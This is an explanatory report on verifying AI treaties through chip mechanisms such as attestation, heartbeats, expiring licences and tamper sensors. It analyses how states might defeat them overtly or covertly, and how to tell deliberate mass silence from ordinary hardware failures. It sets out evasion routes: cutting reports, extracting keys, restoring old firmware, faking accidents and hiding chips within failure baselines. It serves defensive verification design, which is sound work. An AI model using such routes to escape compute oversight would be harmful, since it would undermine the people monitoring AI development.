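# Overt Defeat of AI Chip Mechanisms as an Early Warning of Treaty Breakout

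## What does it mean to defeat a chip mechanism overtly or covertly?

Several proposals for international agreements on artificial intelligence rely on chip mechanisms, which are features in or attached to the chips that train and run AI models. These mechanisms report on a chip's state or use, or limit what it can do. A state that wants to break such an agreement has to defeat them. In an overt defeat, the state disables or bypasses the mechanisms knowing that the other parties will notice. In a covert defeat, it bypasses them while the chips still appear to comply. After an overt defeat, the chips stop reporting, miss their licence renewals or show signs of tampering. Other governments may see this before any forbidden training has started, and could treat it as an early warning.

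No agreement of this kind is known to be in force. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and hold a dialogue on AI in November, but Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reported no major breakthroughs. US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said that in November the two presidents agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither step limits the training of AI models. Claims about how chip mechanisms might be defeated under a treaty therefore rest on engineering designs, simple models and comparison with nuclear monitoring.

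### What an agreement would limit, and why it would monitor chips

Most obviously, a treaty could limit the computing power used in a single training run, since more computing power has so far tended to produce more capable models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty with such limits. It was written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards superhuman AI as an extinction risk. The draft measures computing power in floating-point operations (FLOP), the elementary arithmetic steps of a computation. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, while smaller runs would need no permission. The ceiling is low, because the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, already public when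 the draft appeared, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The draft would also prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer, and the parties would have to check compliance with that ban by other means, such as interviews and whistleblowers. Other agreements might instead cap the number of chips a party may hold, or a model's score on tests of dangerous capabilities.

Chips are the natural place to check such limits because data and algorithms, the other ingredients of AI, are easy to copy and hide. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists three distinctive properties of computing power. Large training runs need physical sites that use a lot of electricity, so other states can detect them. Suppliers can withhold chips from a buyer. The number of operations can be measured and roughly indicates what a model can do. The supply chain also helps because a few companies dominate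 it, including TSMC in fabrication, Nvidia in design and ASML in manufacturing equipment, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). The same paper reports that high-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025% of all chip production as of 2023, so an agreement could single them out and leave nearly all other electronics alone. Chips made before the mechanisms exist would be harder to cover, and factories add to that stock every month until then.

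Chip mechanisms have three functions. Some report on the chip by sending an attestation, a cryptographically signed statement about the chip's identity, firmware and condition, which another party can check. A short attestation sent on a fixed schedule is called a heartbeat, and a missing heartbeat is also a signal. Companies already use related technology for their own purposes. For example, Google remotely checks that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres, according to *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

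Other mechanisms stop or restrict a chip's work unless it has a current operating licence, which is a signed permission with an expiry date. CNAS proposed a security module on each chip that would make the chip's functioning depend on a key that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically. Intel's licences that unlock certain functions of its chips are a commercial forerunner. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes a more heavily protected version, in which thousands of small security blocks in each chip each check for current authorisation, so that an attacker could not rely on a single point of failure.

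The remaining mechanisms react to tampering. Tamper evidence leaves a lasting trace of interference that an inspector or a remote checker can find. Tamper response immediately wipes keys or disables the chip.

A family of designs called flexHEG, for "flexible hardware-enabled guarantee", combines all these functions. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a sealed enclosure that holds the AI chip and a guarantee processor, which sits between the chip and the outside world. The guarantee processor can sign claims about what the chip has done. It can also block the chip unless a new firmware update arrives at a set interval, such as every three months. Breaching the enclosure would wipe the keys that the chip needs to sign its claims, and could also blow microscopic fuses that permanently disable the chip.

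None of these designs is ready to support a treaty. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to build adequate mechanisms, and Ansari allows another four years for the new chips to spread widely enough. The mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least mature of the 20 in Ansari's survey.

### Breakout time, detection time and warning time

Breakout is a party's move from compliance to building the AI capability that the agreement forbids. The term comes from nuclear arms control. The 2015 deal between Iran and six world powers, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, restricted Iran's centrifuges and its stock of enriched uranium so that Iran would need about a year to produce enough material for one bomb. That year was meant to give inspectors time to notice an attempt to build a bomb, and governments time to respond, before it succeeded.

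Three durations describe such a dash. Breakout time runs from the first step of breakout to the forbidden capability. Detection time runs from the same first step until the other parties know of it. Warning time is what remains:

warning time = breakout time − detection time, or zero if detection comes too late.

Suppose a state needs 12 months to reach the forbidden capability. If the other parties find out in month 3, they have nine months of warning, but if they find out in month 14, they have none. A long breakout time therefore gives little warning without prompt detection. An overt defeat can bring detection close to the first step of the breakout, although how close depends on how quickly others can tell whether a mechanism was silenced deliberately or failed.

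It is not always obvious which step begins a breakout involving AI chips. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a continuum of bad faith that runs from private research into ways of compromising the mechanisms to the training of a forbidden model in a secret data centre. Breakout time could be measured from either end. The choice does not affect warning time as long as detection comes after the starting point, because an earlier start lengthens breakout time and detection time by the same amount.

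A September 2026 proposal, written with the approaching Washington summit in mind, applies the Iranian approach to AI. It would limit AI to a level from which a skilled and well-funded team would still need two to three years to reach dangerous capabilities, defined as AI that can improve itself without human help or that enables attacks with biological weapons. The regulators of such a pause could mainly adjust two limits, how capable a model may be and how many chips one party may hold. Tighter chip limits could make up for allowing a more capable model.

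The proposal asks for more than Iran's one year mainly because AI speeds up its own development. A better AI model helps researchers build the next one, whereas having half the uranium for a bomb doesn't help a state enrich the rest any faster. The last stretch before the danger line may therefore go faster than the earlier ones, which also makes AI breakout time hard to estimate. If the estimate is wrong, aiming for three years may still leave one, which the proposal treats as the minimum for slow institutions to react, while aiming for one year may leave only four months. The proposal acknowledges that any such threshold is somewhat arbitrary. The target is also demanding, because the proposal puts full self-improvement only one to two years away at the current pace. A freeze at today's level might therefore fall short, and the proposal favours destroying some of the most capable existing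 models.

### Covert and overt adversaries

The protection a chip mechanism needs depends on who might attack it and how much they mind being discovered. CNAS defined three settings, and O'Gara and colleagues reproduce the definitions. In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and are very averse to discovery. In a covertly adversarial setting, they will spend substantial resources but still want to avoid discovery. In an openly adversarial setting, they will spend very significant resources and are "indifferent to this being discovered".

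This scale combines the attacker's budget with the attacker's fear of discovery, on the assumption that one rises as the other falls. This seems true of most attacks that aim to keep a chip working without its restrictions. It is less true where the mechanism only sends reports, because a government that does not mind the consequences can, at almost no expense, order its data centres to stop sending them.

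The flexHEG series also classifies adversaries by their attitude to discovery, but not by their budget. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) call an adversary covert if it would break the rules only where it expects to escape notice, and overt if it is prepared to break them openly. Their example of covert conduct is the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which dozens of employees were involved in modifying cars to pass tests they should have failed. The cars still looked compliant, as chips would after a covert defeat. Overt conduct has precedents in the nuclear field, where Iran, for example, openly removed monitoring equipment.

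Tamper evidence deters a covert adversary, who fears leaving a trace that an inspector may find, but not a state that has decided to break its commitments openly. Against that state, Petrie and Aarne want tamper response, so that trying to remove the restrictions makes the chip useless before the attacker gains anything. The trace still has some value in the overt case, because the other parties can learn from it that something has happened.

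Secrecy also limits the size of an operation. Petrie and Aarne think a state could assign hundreds of specialists to a covert effort, at constant risk of exposure by intelligence services or random inspections. A state that no longer hides could assign thousands of experts to look for weaknesses and apply whatever they find across all its chips. One compromised chip may be enough to steal a model, but evading licence restrictions could mean modifying thousands or even millions of chips. A breakout that depends on a large training run is therefore harder to hide than a theft.

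An adversary's attitude toward exposure does not determine whether it defeats a mechanism overtly or covertly. A state that would not mind exposure may still keep its first moves secret if secrecy has no downside. A state could also search for weaknesses in secret for years, while every chip still reported normally, and then exploit them all at once in the open. The other parties would see an overt defeat, but only its last stage, and the state might need much less time to reach the forbidden capability than they had assumed.

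### Verification-only and rule-enforcing agreements

The benefit to a state of either kind of defeat depends on what the chips were doing. Aarne and Petrie describe two types of comprehensive agreement. In a verification-only agreement (they call it "verification-based"), the chips report on their use but do not block forbidden work. The parties comply because they expect retaliation if they don't, most likely that the others would stop complying too. In a rule-enforcing agreement ("ruleset-based" in their terms), the chips block forbidden work or stop working without a valid licence. For example, they might block the training of a model above a certain size unless it passes safety checks. Changing the rules would require cryptographic signatures from all the parties, or a large share of them.

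Under a verification-only agreement, a state needs no technical skill to defeat the mechanism overtly. It stops the reports, and all its chips are immediately available for forbidden training. The signal is clear, but the training run could start soon afterwards. Petrie and Aarne treat states under this type of agreement only as covert adversaries, arguing that open non-compliance would make verification unnecessary. They are right that it would establish the breach, but other governments would still have to work out what the chips that no longer report are doing and how much time is left to respond.

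Under a rule-enforcing agreement, a state gains nothing just by stopping its chips from reporting. It has to defeat the restrictions themselves on enough chips to matter, and tamper response may destroy some of those chips. If the state starts this work only after revealing that it intends to break out, the others get extra time. A state that can make its own chips could instead resume making them without the mechanisms, but this is slower and would also give the others a chance to react. An agreement could mix the two types, blocking the most dangerous kinds of training outright and requiring reporting for the rest.

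The same restrictions hold back the parties that want to respond. If one side breaches a verification-only agreement, the other can redirect its own chips immediately, which keeps the violator's head start small but may set off a sudden and dangerous race. If one side breaches a rule-enforcing agreement, the other side's chips still enforce the rules, and it may need longer to free them than the violator did, especially if the violator prepared in secret. Aarne and Petrie consider this the more worrying failure. In their worst case, a state covertly finds a flaw that frees a very large number of chips quickly, then refuses to sign any change to the rules, so that it alone escapes them.

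## What does a monitored chip report, and what does its silence show?

How much other governments learn from an overt defeat, and how soon, depends on what messages they expect from the chips and when those messages are due.

### A single attestation

Attestation relies on a pair of cryptographic keys that each chip receives at the factory. The private key stays inside the chip and signs its messages. Anyone with the matching public key can check a signature but cannot produce one. The public keys go into a registry, which the manufacturer normally keeps. Petrie and Aarne note that NVIDIA already supports this kind of lookup for chips in facilities with no outside connection. For states that distrust the manufacturer or its government, Petrie and Aarne suggest that every party that monitors production publish its own list of keys, so that outsiders could compare the lists for discrepancies.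 Aarne and Petrie also propose that the registry record who owns each chip and ideally where it is, because other governments need to know whose chip it is before they can inspect it or retaliate for its misuse.

First, a verifier, perhaps an international body or another government, sends the chip a challenge, a long random number that the verifier has never used before. The chip combines this number with a fingerprint of its firmware and a note of its condition, such as whether its tamper sensors are intact, then signs the result with its private key and sends it back. The verifier finds the chip's public key in the registry and checks the signature. It also confirms that the reply contains the number it just sent and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved firmware.

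The random number prevents a state from recording a good reply and replaying it after disabling the mechanism, and the registry prevents it from answering with a key it made itself. A small piece of code that nobody can change after manufacture takes the firmware's fingerprint before the firmware starts, because altered firmware could report whatever value the verifier expects. Chips would also have to prevent a state from reinstalling earlier firmware. Otherwise, as Aarne and Petrie point out, a state could attest to the latest rules, quietly restore the old firmware and break them.

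A valid reply shows that something holding this chip's private key answered just now and reported approved firmware. If a state has extracted the key, the reply may be forged, which would be a covert defeat. Even a genuine reply doesn't reveal what the chip was doing last week, unless the firmware keeps records.

In the flexHEG design, the guarantee processor logs how many operations contributed to each result and passes the log along when chips exchange data, so a finished model comes with a tally of the computation behind it. Petrie and Aarne estimate that the log for a very large cluster, with a million separate sources, would take up about 30 megabytes, a small addition to the gigabytes that chips exchange during training. The owner could then prove that a model took fewer operations than the treaty allows without disclosing the exact number. Petrie and colleagues extend the method to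 show that a state has not carried out a secret training run. If the signed records of permitted work and idle time add up to a data centre's full capacity, there was none left for such a run.

The exchange can also show that the chip is within a certain distance of a server. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) describes chips that periodically exchange a short message, or ping, with servers in known places. Nothing travels faster than light, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. An owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer.

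### Heartbeats

A single attestation describes a chip at one moment, but if the chip sends regular attestations, or heartbeats, the verifier also knows when to expect the next one. Petrie and Aarne propose that each chip frequently send an "all OK" signal, and that someone investigate any chip that fails to send it on time. Their proposal addresses a narrower problem than treaty breakout. A chip that detects tampering can wipe its secrets, but the people who rely on it also have to find out, so that they don't entrust it with confidential data again. Under a treaty, the owner of the silent chip would be the suspect, and the investigator would be a foreign government or an international body that would first have to obtain access to the site.

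The delay before an alarm follows from the schedule. Suppose that chips report every *h* hours and that the verifier waits a grace period of *g* hours before it treats a missing message as a signal. A state that silences its chips immediately after a report gains the whole interval:

longest delay = *h* + *g*.

A state planning a breakout can choose when to act, so it is safer for the other parties to plan for the longest delay, *h* + *g*, than for the average of *h*/2 + *g* that they would see if it acted at a random moment. The alarm comes within seven hours with hourly heartbeats and a six-hour grace period, but it can take four days with daily heartbeats and a three-day grace period. The messages are tiny and the interval is easy to shorten, so the grace period would probably account for most of the delay, since it has to be long enough to absorb ordinary network and power failures.

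Secret facilities may be unable to report so often. Petrie and Aarne note that licences can reach a chip through any channel, without an internet connection. They suggest delivering frequent licences through data diodes, links that physically carry data in only one direction, to avoid any risk of a leak. But heartbeats have to leave the facility, and an intelligence agency might refuse to let its data centre send out anything every hour, even a message containing only a time and a signature. A treaty might have to let such sites hand over their heartbeats in weekly batches, and the time between batches would then determine how long a missing heartbeat could go unnoticed.

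A missed heartbeat means only that the verifier received no valid message signed with that chip's key. The verifier cannot tell from this whether the cause was a government order, a cut cable, a power failure, a wiped key or the chip being moved to another site. It may be able to explain part of the gap if the chip starts reporting again. Aarne and Petrie propose that flexHEG devices log when they are switched on and off, and that owners be required to explain any periods without power at the next inspection. If the chip never reports again, nobody outside the country can get that log without seizing or inspecting the chip.

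### Missed licence renewals

Operating licences work on a slower schedule. In the flexHEG scheme, an onboard clock tracks how long the current firmware may still run. Aarne and Petrie suggest lifetimes of about one month for the first versions, so that developers can fix bugs quickly, and longer ones once the firmware is stable. With a three-month lifetime and no other signal, a state that defects the day after a renewal has nearly three months, plus any grace period, before anyone expects another renewal. Petrie and Aarne write that a shorter lifetime brings new rules into force sooner but burdens operators more.

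Staggered expiry dates would expose a large defection sooner. If 100,000 chips hold 90-day licences with evenly spread expiry dates, about 1,100 come up for renewal each day, and the issuer would notice within days if requests stopped completely. The state could get around this by renewing every licence shortly before it defects. To counter that, the issuer would have to refuse early requests or treat a rush of them as a warning.

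A licence issuer may not be able to detect a missed renewal. If the issuer publishes a licence that any compliant chip can load without reporting back, it cannot tell which chips have done so. The issuer learns from renewals only when the owner has to request them or supply something in exchange. Petrie and Aarne describe one such exchange, in which chips get new licences only after auditors receive evidence that the chips have followed the rules.

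Some licences run out with use rather than on a set date. In the version CNAS describes, the chip throttles or turns off once it has performed the authorised number of operations. The owner of an idle chip therefore doesn't need to renew, however long it stays idle. Petrie and Aarne warn that an operator could secretly save up usage time this way, and suggest requiring usage reports. A licence that expires on a set date is better for early warning.

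A missed renewal shows that a chip's permission has lapsed. If the licence check still works, the chip has stopped or gone into a restricted mode, and the owner may have retired it. If the state has defeated the check, the chip keeps working. The issuer cannot tell from the missing request whether the check still works. The issuers may also have caused the lapse themselves, because if every major party has to sign each update, a quarrel between them could let everybody's firmware expire at once. Aarne and Petrie would therefore allow a smaller group, such as a majority, to extend the current version.

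An agreement that enforces rules has good reason to use licences, even though the signal is slow. Petrie and colleagues argue that an expiring licence is the only reliable way to switch off a chip remotely, because the owner controls what reaches the chip and could block any command to stop.

They also describe a way to get some warning before the restrictions lapse. Parties could voluntarily bind their chips to a set of rules for a fixed period, and promise to renew some time before it ends. If a 90-day commitment is due for renewal on day 60, a party that doesn't renew reveals its intentions while its chips still have to obey the rules for another 30 days. This works well against a state that waits for its commitments to run out, but gives no extra time against one that has already found a way around them.

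### Tamper reports

The flexHEG enclosure would detect tampering electrically. In one design that Petrie and Aarne describe, a thin conductor winds back and forth through the walls, and a circuit measures its capacitance. Another design measures the resistance of a conducting mesh. Breaking through the wall changes either measurement. An intruding object also alters how radio signals propagate inside the enclosure, but the developers of the prototype that Petrie and Aarne cite had tested this method only with metallic probes. Additional sensors can detect radiation, lasers, and abnormal voltages and temperatures. A battery keeps all of them running when the chip has no outside power.

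Cooling makes such an enclosure hard to build for AI chips. A single NVIDIA B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so the wall has to let air or liquid through while keeping tools out. Designers could put a whole server rack inside one enclosure, which is easier to develop and fits more types of chip. But the more chips an enclosure holds, the more likely one is to break, and technicians cannot replace it without setting off the sensors. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare chips so the system can tolerate a few failures.

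With active sensors, the device can wipe its keys within milliseconds of a breach, after which it cannot sign a valid tamper report. A designer could have it send a signed warning before the wipe, but this would give the attacker extra time. The state could also block the warning by disconnecting the chip from the network before tampering with it. The other parties should therefore expect tampering to appear as a missed heartbeat, with the same delay as any other missed heartbeat.

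Some designs don't need to wipe the key, because the chip computes it from measurements of the enclosure wall's electrical properties, a technique known as a physically unclonable function. Damage to the wall changes the measurements, so the chip can no longer reconstruct the key. This works without a battery. However, generating the key can take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks unless the enclosure also has active sensors.

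With simpler tamper evidence, such as a seal, inspectors find signs of tampering only when they visit. If they visit once a year, the signs may go unseen for most of a year. Cameras can shorten this delay. Aarne and Petrie propose tamper-resistant cameras that a trusted party would install and whose view would reveal nothing about the computations.

A signed tamper report that gets out is more specific than silence because it links a disturbance to one registered chip at a particular time. It doesn't show who was responsible or whether they succeeded, and it may be a false alarm, since sensors can react to faults and rough handling. Petrie and colleagues propose keeping the tamper sensors separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can set them off remotely. With that design, a state whose chips reported tampering by the thousand could not easily blame a hostile command from abroad.

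### What silent chips may be doing

Under a verification-only agreement, a silent chip may be running at full speed, even if its private key has been wiped. Without the key, the chip can no longer sign and may lose access to encrypted data, but its arithmetic circuits are unharmed.

Silence would reliably mean that a chip had stopped only if the tamper response also disabled the hardware and worked as intended. Petrie and Aarne list several ways to disable it, including releasing stored electrical charge to overload the circuits and building in components that change permanently when triggered. Manufacturers would have to design those components into the chip from the start, but the stored charge might suit existing chips. A less destructive option is to encrypt something the chip needs to run, such as its firmware, with the key that tampering destroys. But a single leaked copy of the firmware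 could put every such chip back into service. None of these responses would start if the owner of a verification-only chip merely unplugged the reporting link.

Chips can do a lot of computation during the reporting delay. An NVIDIA H100, a chip from 2022, has a peak speed of roughly 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) per second at a precision common in training. If a training run achieves 40% of this peak, 10,000 such chips would perform 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. The following table applies that rate to some possible schedules, assuming that the chips are free to do forbidden work and the run is ready to start.

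| Signal and schedule | Longest delay | Computation in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly heartbeat, 6 hours' grace | 7 hours | 1 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Daily heartbeat, 3 days' grace | 4 days | 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 30-day licence, 7 days' grace | 37 days | 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 90-day licence, 7 days' grace | 97 days | 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

With hourly heartbeats, the alarm would come when the run was a tenth of the way to 10²⁴ FLOP, the ceiling in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty. With a 90-day licence and no other signal, the state could exceed the ceiling more than thirtyfold before anyone noticed. O'Gara and colleagues give more than 100,000 H100s as an example of what leading developers use, and that many chips could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in seven hours. A state that passed the ceiling would not necessarily have built a dangerous system, but licences would delay the alarm far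 longer than heartbeats, and a treaty that relied on licences alone would lose much of the benefit of an overt signal.

Silent chips still draw power and give off heat. Ansari rates power monitoring as already deployable for detecting large-scale computing in general, and notes that infrared imaging can reveal undeclared data centres. Power monitoring could help show that a silent data centre is busy, but power use alone does not distinguish AI training from, say, climate simulation. According to Ansari, no published study has measured how often such monitoring would misclassify one as the other.

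### What exists at the end of 2026

NVIDIA already sells chips with attestation, meaning they can sign a report on their identity and firmware. Software on the server can request this report through NVIDIA's tools. The feature is for customers who want to protect their data on someone else's computers. Treaty monitoring would be harder, because the chip's owner would be the potential attacker. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne wrote that NVIDIA did not claim its related system for protecting data during computation could withstand sophisticated physical tampering. CNAS says more generally that designers of commercial mechanisms do not usually plan for a well-resourced attacker who has physical possession of the hardware.

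The product closest to a heartbeat is Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service for data-centre chips that NVIDIA made generally available in May 2026. Customers install a software agent on their servers. According to NVIDIA, the service lists a customer's chips across sites, sends alerts about errors and unusual power use or temperature, and includes integrity checks and attestation. According to a summary of the announcement on daily.dev, a news site for software developers, the agent streams its measurements continuously and the cryptographic checks cover the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. Because the agent runs on the customer's own server, the customer could remove it.

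NVIDIA can also estimate where chips are. Outlook Business' *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running*, relaying a Reuters report, describes software that infers a chip's country from attestation data and from communication delays with NVIDIA's servers, starting with Blackwell chips. NVIDIA described the service as optional when it presented its fleet software in December 2025. It also told the broadcaster CNBC, in a report that Vietnam Star republished, that the software lets nobody disable chips: "There is no kill switch." A voluntary service can provide frequent reports, but their absence means very little, since a customer may leave at any time.

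Tamper protection for AI chips is less advanced. As of April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices on the market, from IBM and Private Machines, with the highest rating under FIPS 140, a US government standard for cryptographic hardware. Nobody had publicly broken them, although an attack had broken an older IBM model. Adapting such protection to AI chips would mean fitting it around different hardware and removing far more heat. Petrie and Aarne thought a basic tamper-evident enclosure for AI data centres could be ready in one to three years, but that states could probably compromise even the best enclosures then available. The flexHEG prototype they mention measures a chip's power use and so demonstrates only part of the design.

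On-chip metering, which records a chip's work, is also at an early stage. In April 2026 Ansari classed it as plausible but still without working prototypes. The H100 already has counters for operations, memory access and power, but its designers intended them for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest basis for metering against an adversary.

In the United States, the Chip Security Act would make some reporting on exported chips compulsory, with the aim of stopping the smuggling of advanced chips to China. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. It would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a mechanism that can verify whether someone has diverted a chip. Either periodic on-site audits or location pings would be enough. An earlier text, the House Rules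 Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), also allows a US-headquartered company to certify periodically that all its chips are accounted for, without any signature from the chips themselves.

None of these options would provide a continuous signal unless the Commerce Department chose pings and set a short interval. Rehman, who writes as a layperson, objects that periodic audits let an owner move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive, and would prefer random or short-notice visits. The Senate bill would require location verification within 180 days, according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*. For tamper prevention and workload verification, which matter more to a treaty, it would begin with a one-year study and leave any requirement until later.

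The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, has since said that NVIDIA representatives privately told him they could implement the measures (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). NVIDIA has not confirmed this.

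The Act is close to passage but is not yet law. In July 2026, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026) listed it among three chip bills due to join the Senate's version of the annual defence bill. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled support for the chip measures on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that his was the last approval the package needed before its inclusion, and that the text of the defence bill could appear within days. If Congress passes the Act, the US government will learn more about where exported chips are, but other governments will learn nothing more about the chips inside the United States.

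## How can deliberate silence be told from breakdowns and lost chips?

AI chips break down every day, so the parties to an agreement would constantly see missing heartbeats even if no one were cheating. One silent chip is therefore very weak evidence of a breakout. If ten thousand chips fall silent within an hour, that is clearly not a coincidence, but the failures may still share an innocent cause, such as a power cut.

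### How often AI chips fail

The best-known public figures on interruptions come from Meta, which trained its Llama 3 language model on about 16,000 chips. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the company's own account, reports 466 interruptions in 54 days of training. Meta had planned 47 of them, for instance to upgrade firmware, and attributed about 78% of the other 419 to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. The breakdown by component lists faulty chips as 30.1% of unexpected interruptions, but its count of 148 out of 419 is 35%. This small inconsistency does not affect the total.

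*The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) gives the cluster's exact size as 16,384 NVIDIA H100s. The 419 unexpected interruptions occurred about once every three hours, which scales to roughly 470 a day per million chips.

Those data are from 2024. More recently, *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma et al., 2026) reported 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers in a Meta training job on about 32,000 chips. With eight chips to a server, that is about 290 a day per million chips. But the paper also put the failure rate of a 100,000-chip cluster at one every 18 minutes, or 800 a day per million chips. Other companies' figures are vaguer. IBM has reported hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month, according to *ReviveMoE* (2026). If those rates apply to individual chips, they mean roughly 670 to 1,700 failures a day per million.

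Most of these figures count interruptions to training, not silent chips. A software bug can stop a training job while every chip keeps sending heartbeats, and a failed power supply may silence all eight chips in a server. Many faults also clear up quickly. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) reports 58 incidents in a year of running 128 second-hand chips. The operators fixed 50 of the incidents with resets, and the other eight required replacing five CPUs, two network cards and one AI chip. The sample is small and the chips were old, but the results suggest that most silent chips would soon be back, perhaps within the grace period.

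The chip mechanisms would add failures of their own, since tamper sensors, batteries and guarantee processors can break. Petrie and Aarne make keeping false positives rare a design goal, but no large fleet of such devices exists on which to measure the rate. The parties would probably need a trial period to learn what silence from ordinary failures looks like.

A chip's sudden silence is not suspicious in itself, because a chip that breaks down innocently may also vanish without warning. *When GPUs Fail Quietly* (Bidollahkhani, Nordsiek and Kunkel, 2026) studied cases at a German computing centre in which a server abruptly lost contact with one of its chips. In the five cases with complete records, the main sign of trouble was that some or all of the chip's data disappeared. Temperature and power readings gave little or no advance notice.

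Other faults do give early signs. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that predicts four types of chip failure in a cluster run by ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. When it predicted a failure, the warning typically came 17 to 36 hours ahead, depending on the type. A state could offer a chip's readings from before the failure to support its claim that the chip had broken. But the system missed between 20% and 67% of failures, so the lack of an early sign would be only weak evidence against the claim.

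### When an excess is larger than chance

Suppose a state has a million monitored chips, of which 500 a day on average fall silent for longer than the grace period. This number is illustrative. It lies within the range of Meta's figures and is probably too high, given how many faults clear up quickly. If the chips fail independently of one another, the daily count follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean:

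standard deviation = √500 ≈ 22.

On about 95% of days, between 455 and 545 chips would fall silent. The count becomes steadier, relative to its size, as the fleet grows:

| Chips in the fleet | Expected silent per day | Standard deviation | Deviation as share of expected number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 141% |
| 10,000 | 5 | 2.2 | 45% |
| 100,000 | 50 | 7 | 14% |
| 1,000,000 | 500 | 22 | 4.5% |

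An alarm set five standard deviations above the average would go off at 612 silent chips. Chance alone would produce that many in one day less than once in a thousand years.

That threshold is too low for a real fleet, because failures come in clusters. If chips always failed in whole servers of eight, the standard deviation would rise by a factor of √8, to about 63. The failure rate also shifts with the weather and the age of the equipment. Allowing for a drift of 10%, or 50 chips a day, gives a combined standard deviation of √(63² + 50²) ≈ 81 and an alarm at about 900 silent chips. Even with this higher threshold, an excess of 400 chips, or 0.04% of the fleet, would trigger the alarm.

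The parties would need to update the expected number regularly. *AIReSim* (2026) explains that hardware failures typically follow a "bath-tub" curve, with systematic faults concentrated at the start and end of a component's life. New designs also have faults that take time to fix. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) reports that after Meta introduced AMD's MI350X chip, the chip's training-failure rate more than halved from its peak as engineers fixed the faults. An alarm tuned to older chips might go off repeatedly while a state installed a new generation. But if the parties set the expected number during a new chip's first months and never lowered it, a state could later hide many chips in the gap between expected and actual failures.

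Requiring the excess to last would remove some false alarms. The ByteDance system issues an alert only if several of its most recent readings exceed a threshold. When Sun and colleagues dropped this requirement, the share of correct alerts for one type of fault fell from 61% to 29%. In production, the company tuned the system to give fewer false alerts, because each one led to costly checks. A treaty monitor could similarly wait until the excess had shown up in, say, three of the last four hourly heartbeats. That would delay the warning by only a few hours, and a false accusation between governments could do far more harm than an unnecessary repair.

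A breakout that needs many chips at once would set off such an alarm. If 10,000 chips stopped reporting on one day, that day's count would be more than 100 standard deviations above normal. The other parties would know immediately that something unusual had happened, but not what had caused it.

### Failures with a shared cause

Independent failures average out across a large fleet, but failures with a shared cause do not. One power line may serve 100,000 chips, one network connection may carry all their heartbeats, and one firmware update may reach every chip of the same model. If the network connection fails, 100,000 heartbeats disappear together, 200 times the normal daily number in the example. The Poisson calculation assumes that chips fail independently, so it would give such an accident a probability of almost zero.

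Operating records also show smaller failures of this sort. Facility and environmental faults accounted for 13% of the repair tickets in the ByteDance cluster, compared with 41% for hardware and 46% for software. Network switches and cables caused 35 of the 419 unexpected interruptions to Llama 3's training. Salpekar and colleagues describe a firmware bug that left a growing number of storage drives unable to save data. The bug helped raise a previously negligible type of fault to 18% of all interruptions. The chips can also strain their own power supply. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that power use can change abruptly by tens of megawatts when tens of thousands of chips start or stop together.

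The other parties can narrow down the cause by looking at which chips fell silent. The table shows what they might expect in four cases.

| Cause | Chips that fall silent | Other signs |
|---|---|---|
| Power cut | All models in one building or district | The site cools down and its neighbours lose power |
| Network fault | All models behind one connection | The site stays warm, and heartbeats return with the connection |
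| Faulty firmware update | One model or firmware version, often in several countries | The silence begins soon after the update's release |
| Government order | One country's chips, across many sites, models and networks | The silence stops at the border, and the sites may stay busy |

A state that knows what the others look for can imitate an accident. It could silence one site at a time and blame the power company, or wait for a real storm. The parties could make this harder by reducing the number of accidental mass silences, so that any silence is more suspicious. A second, separate network connection at each large site would prevent many accidental silences, and so would installing firmware updates in stages rather than across a whole fleet on the same day.

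### What a mass silence implies

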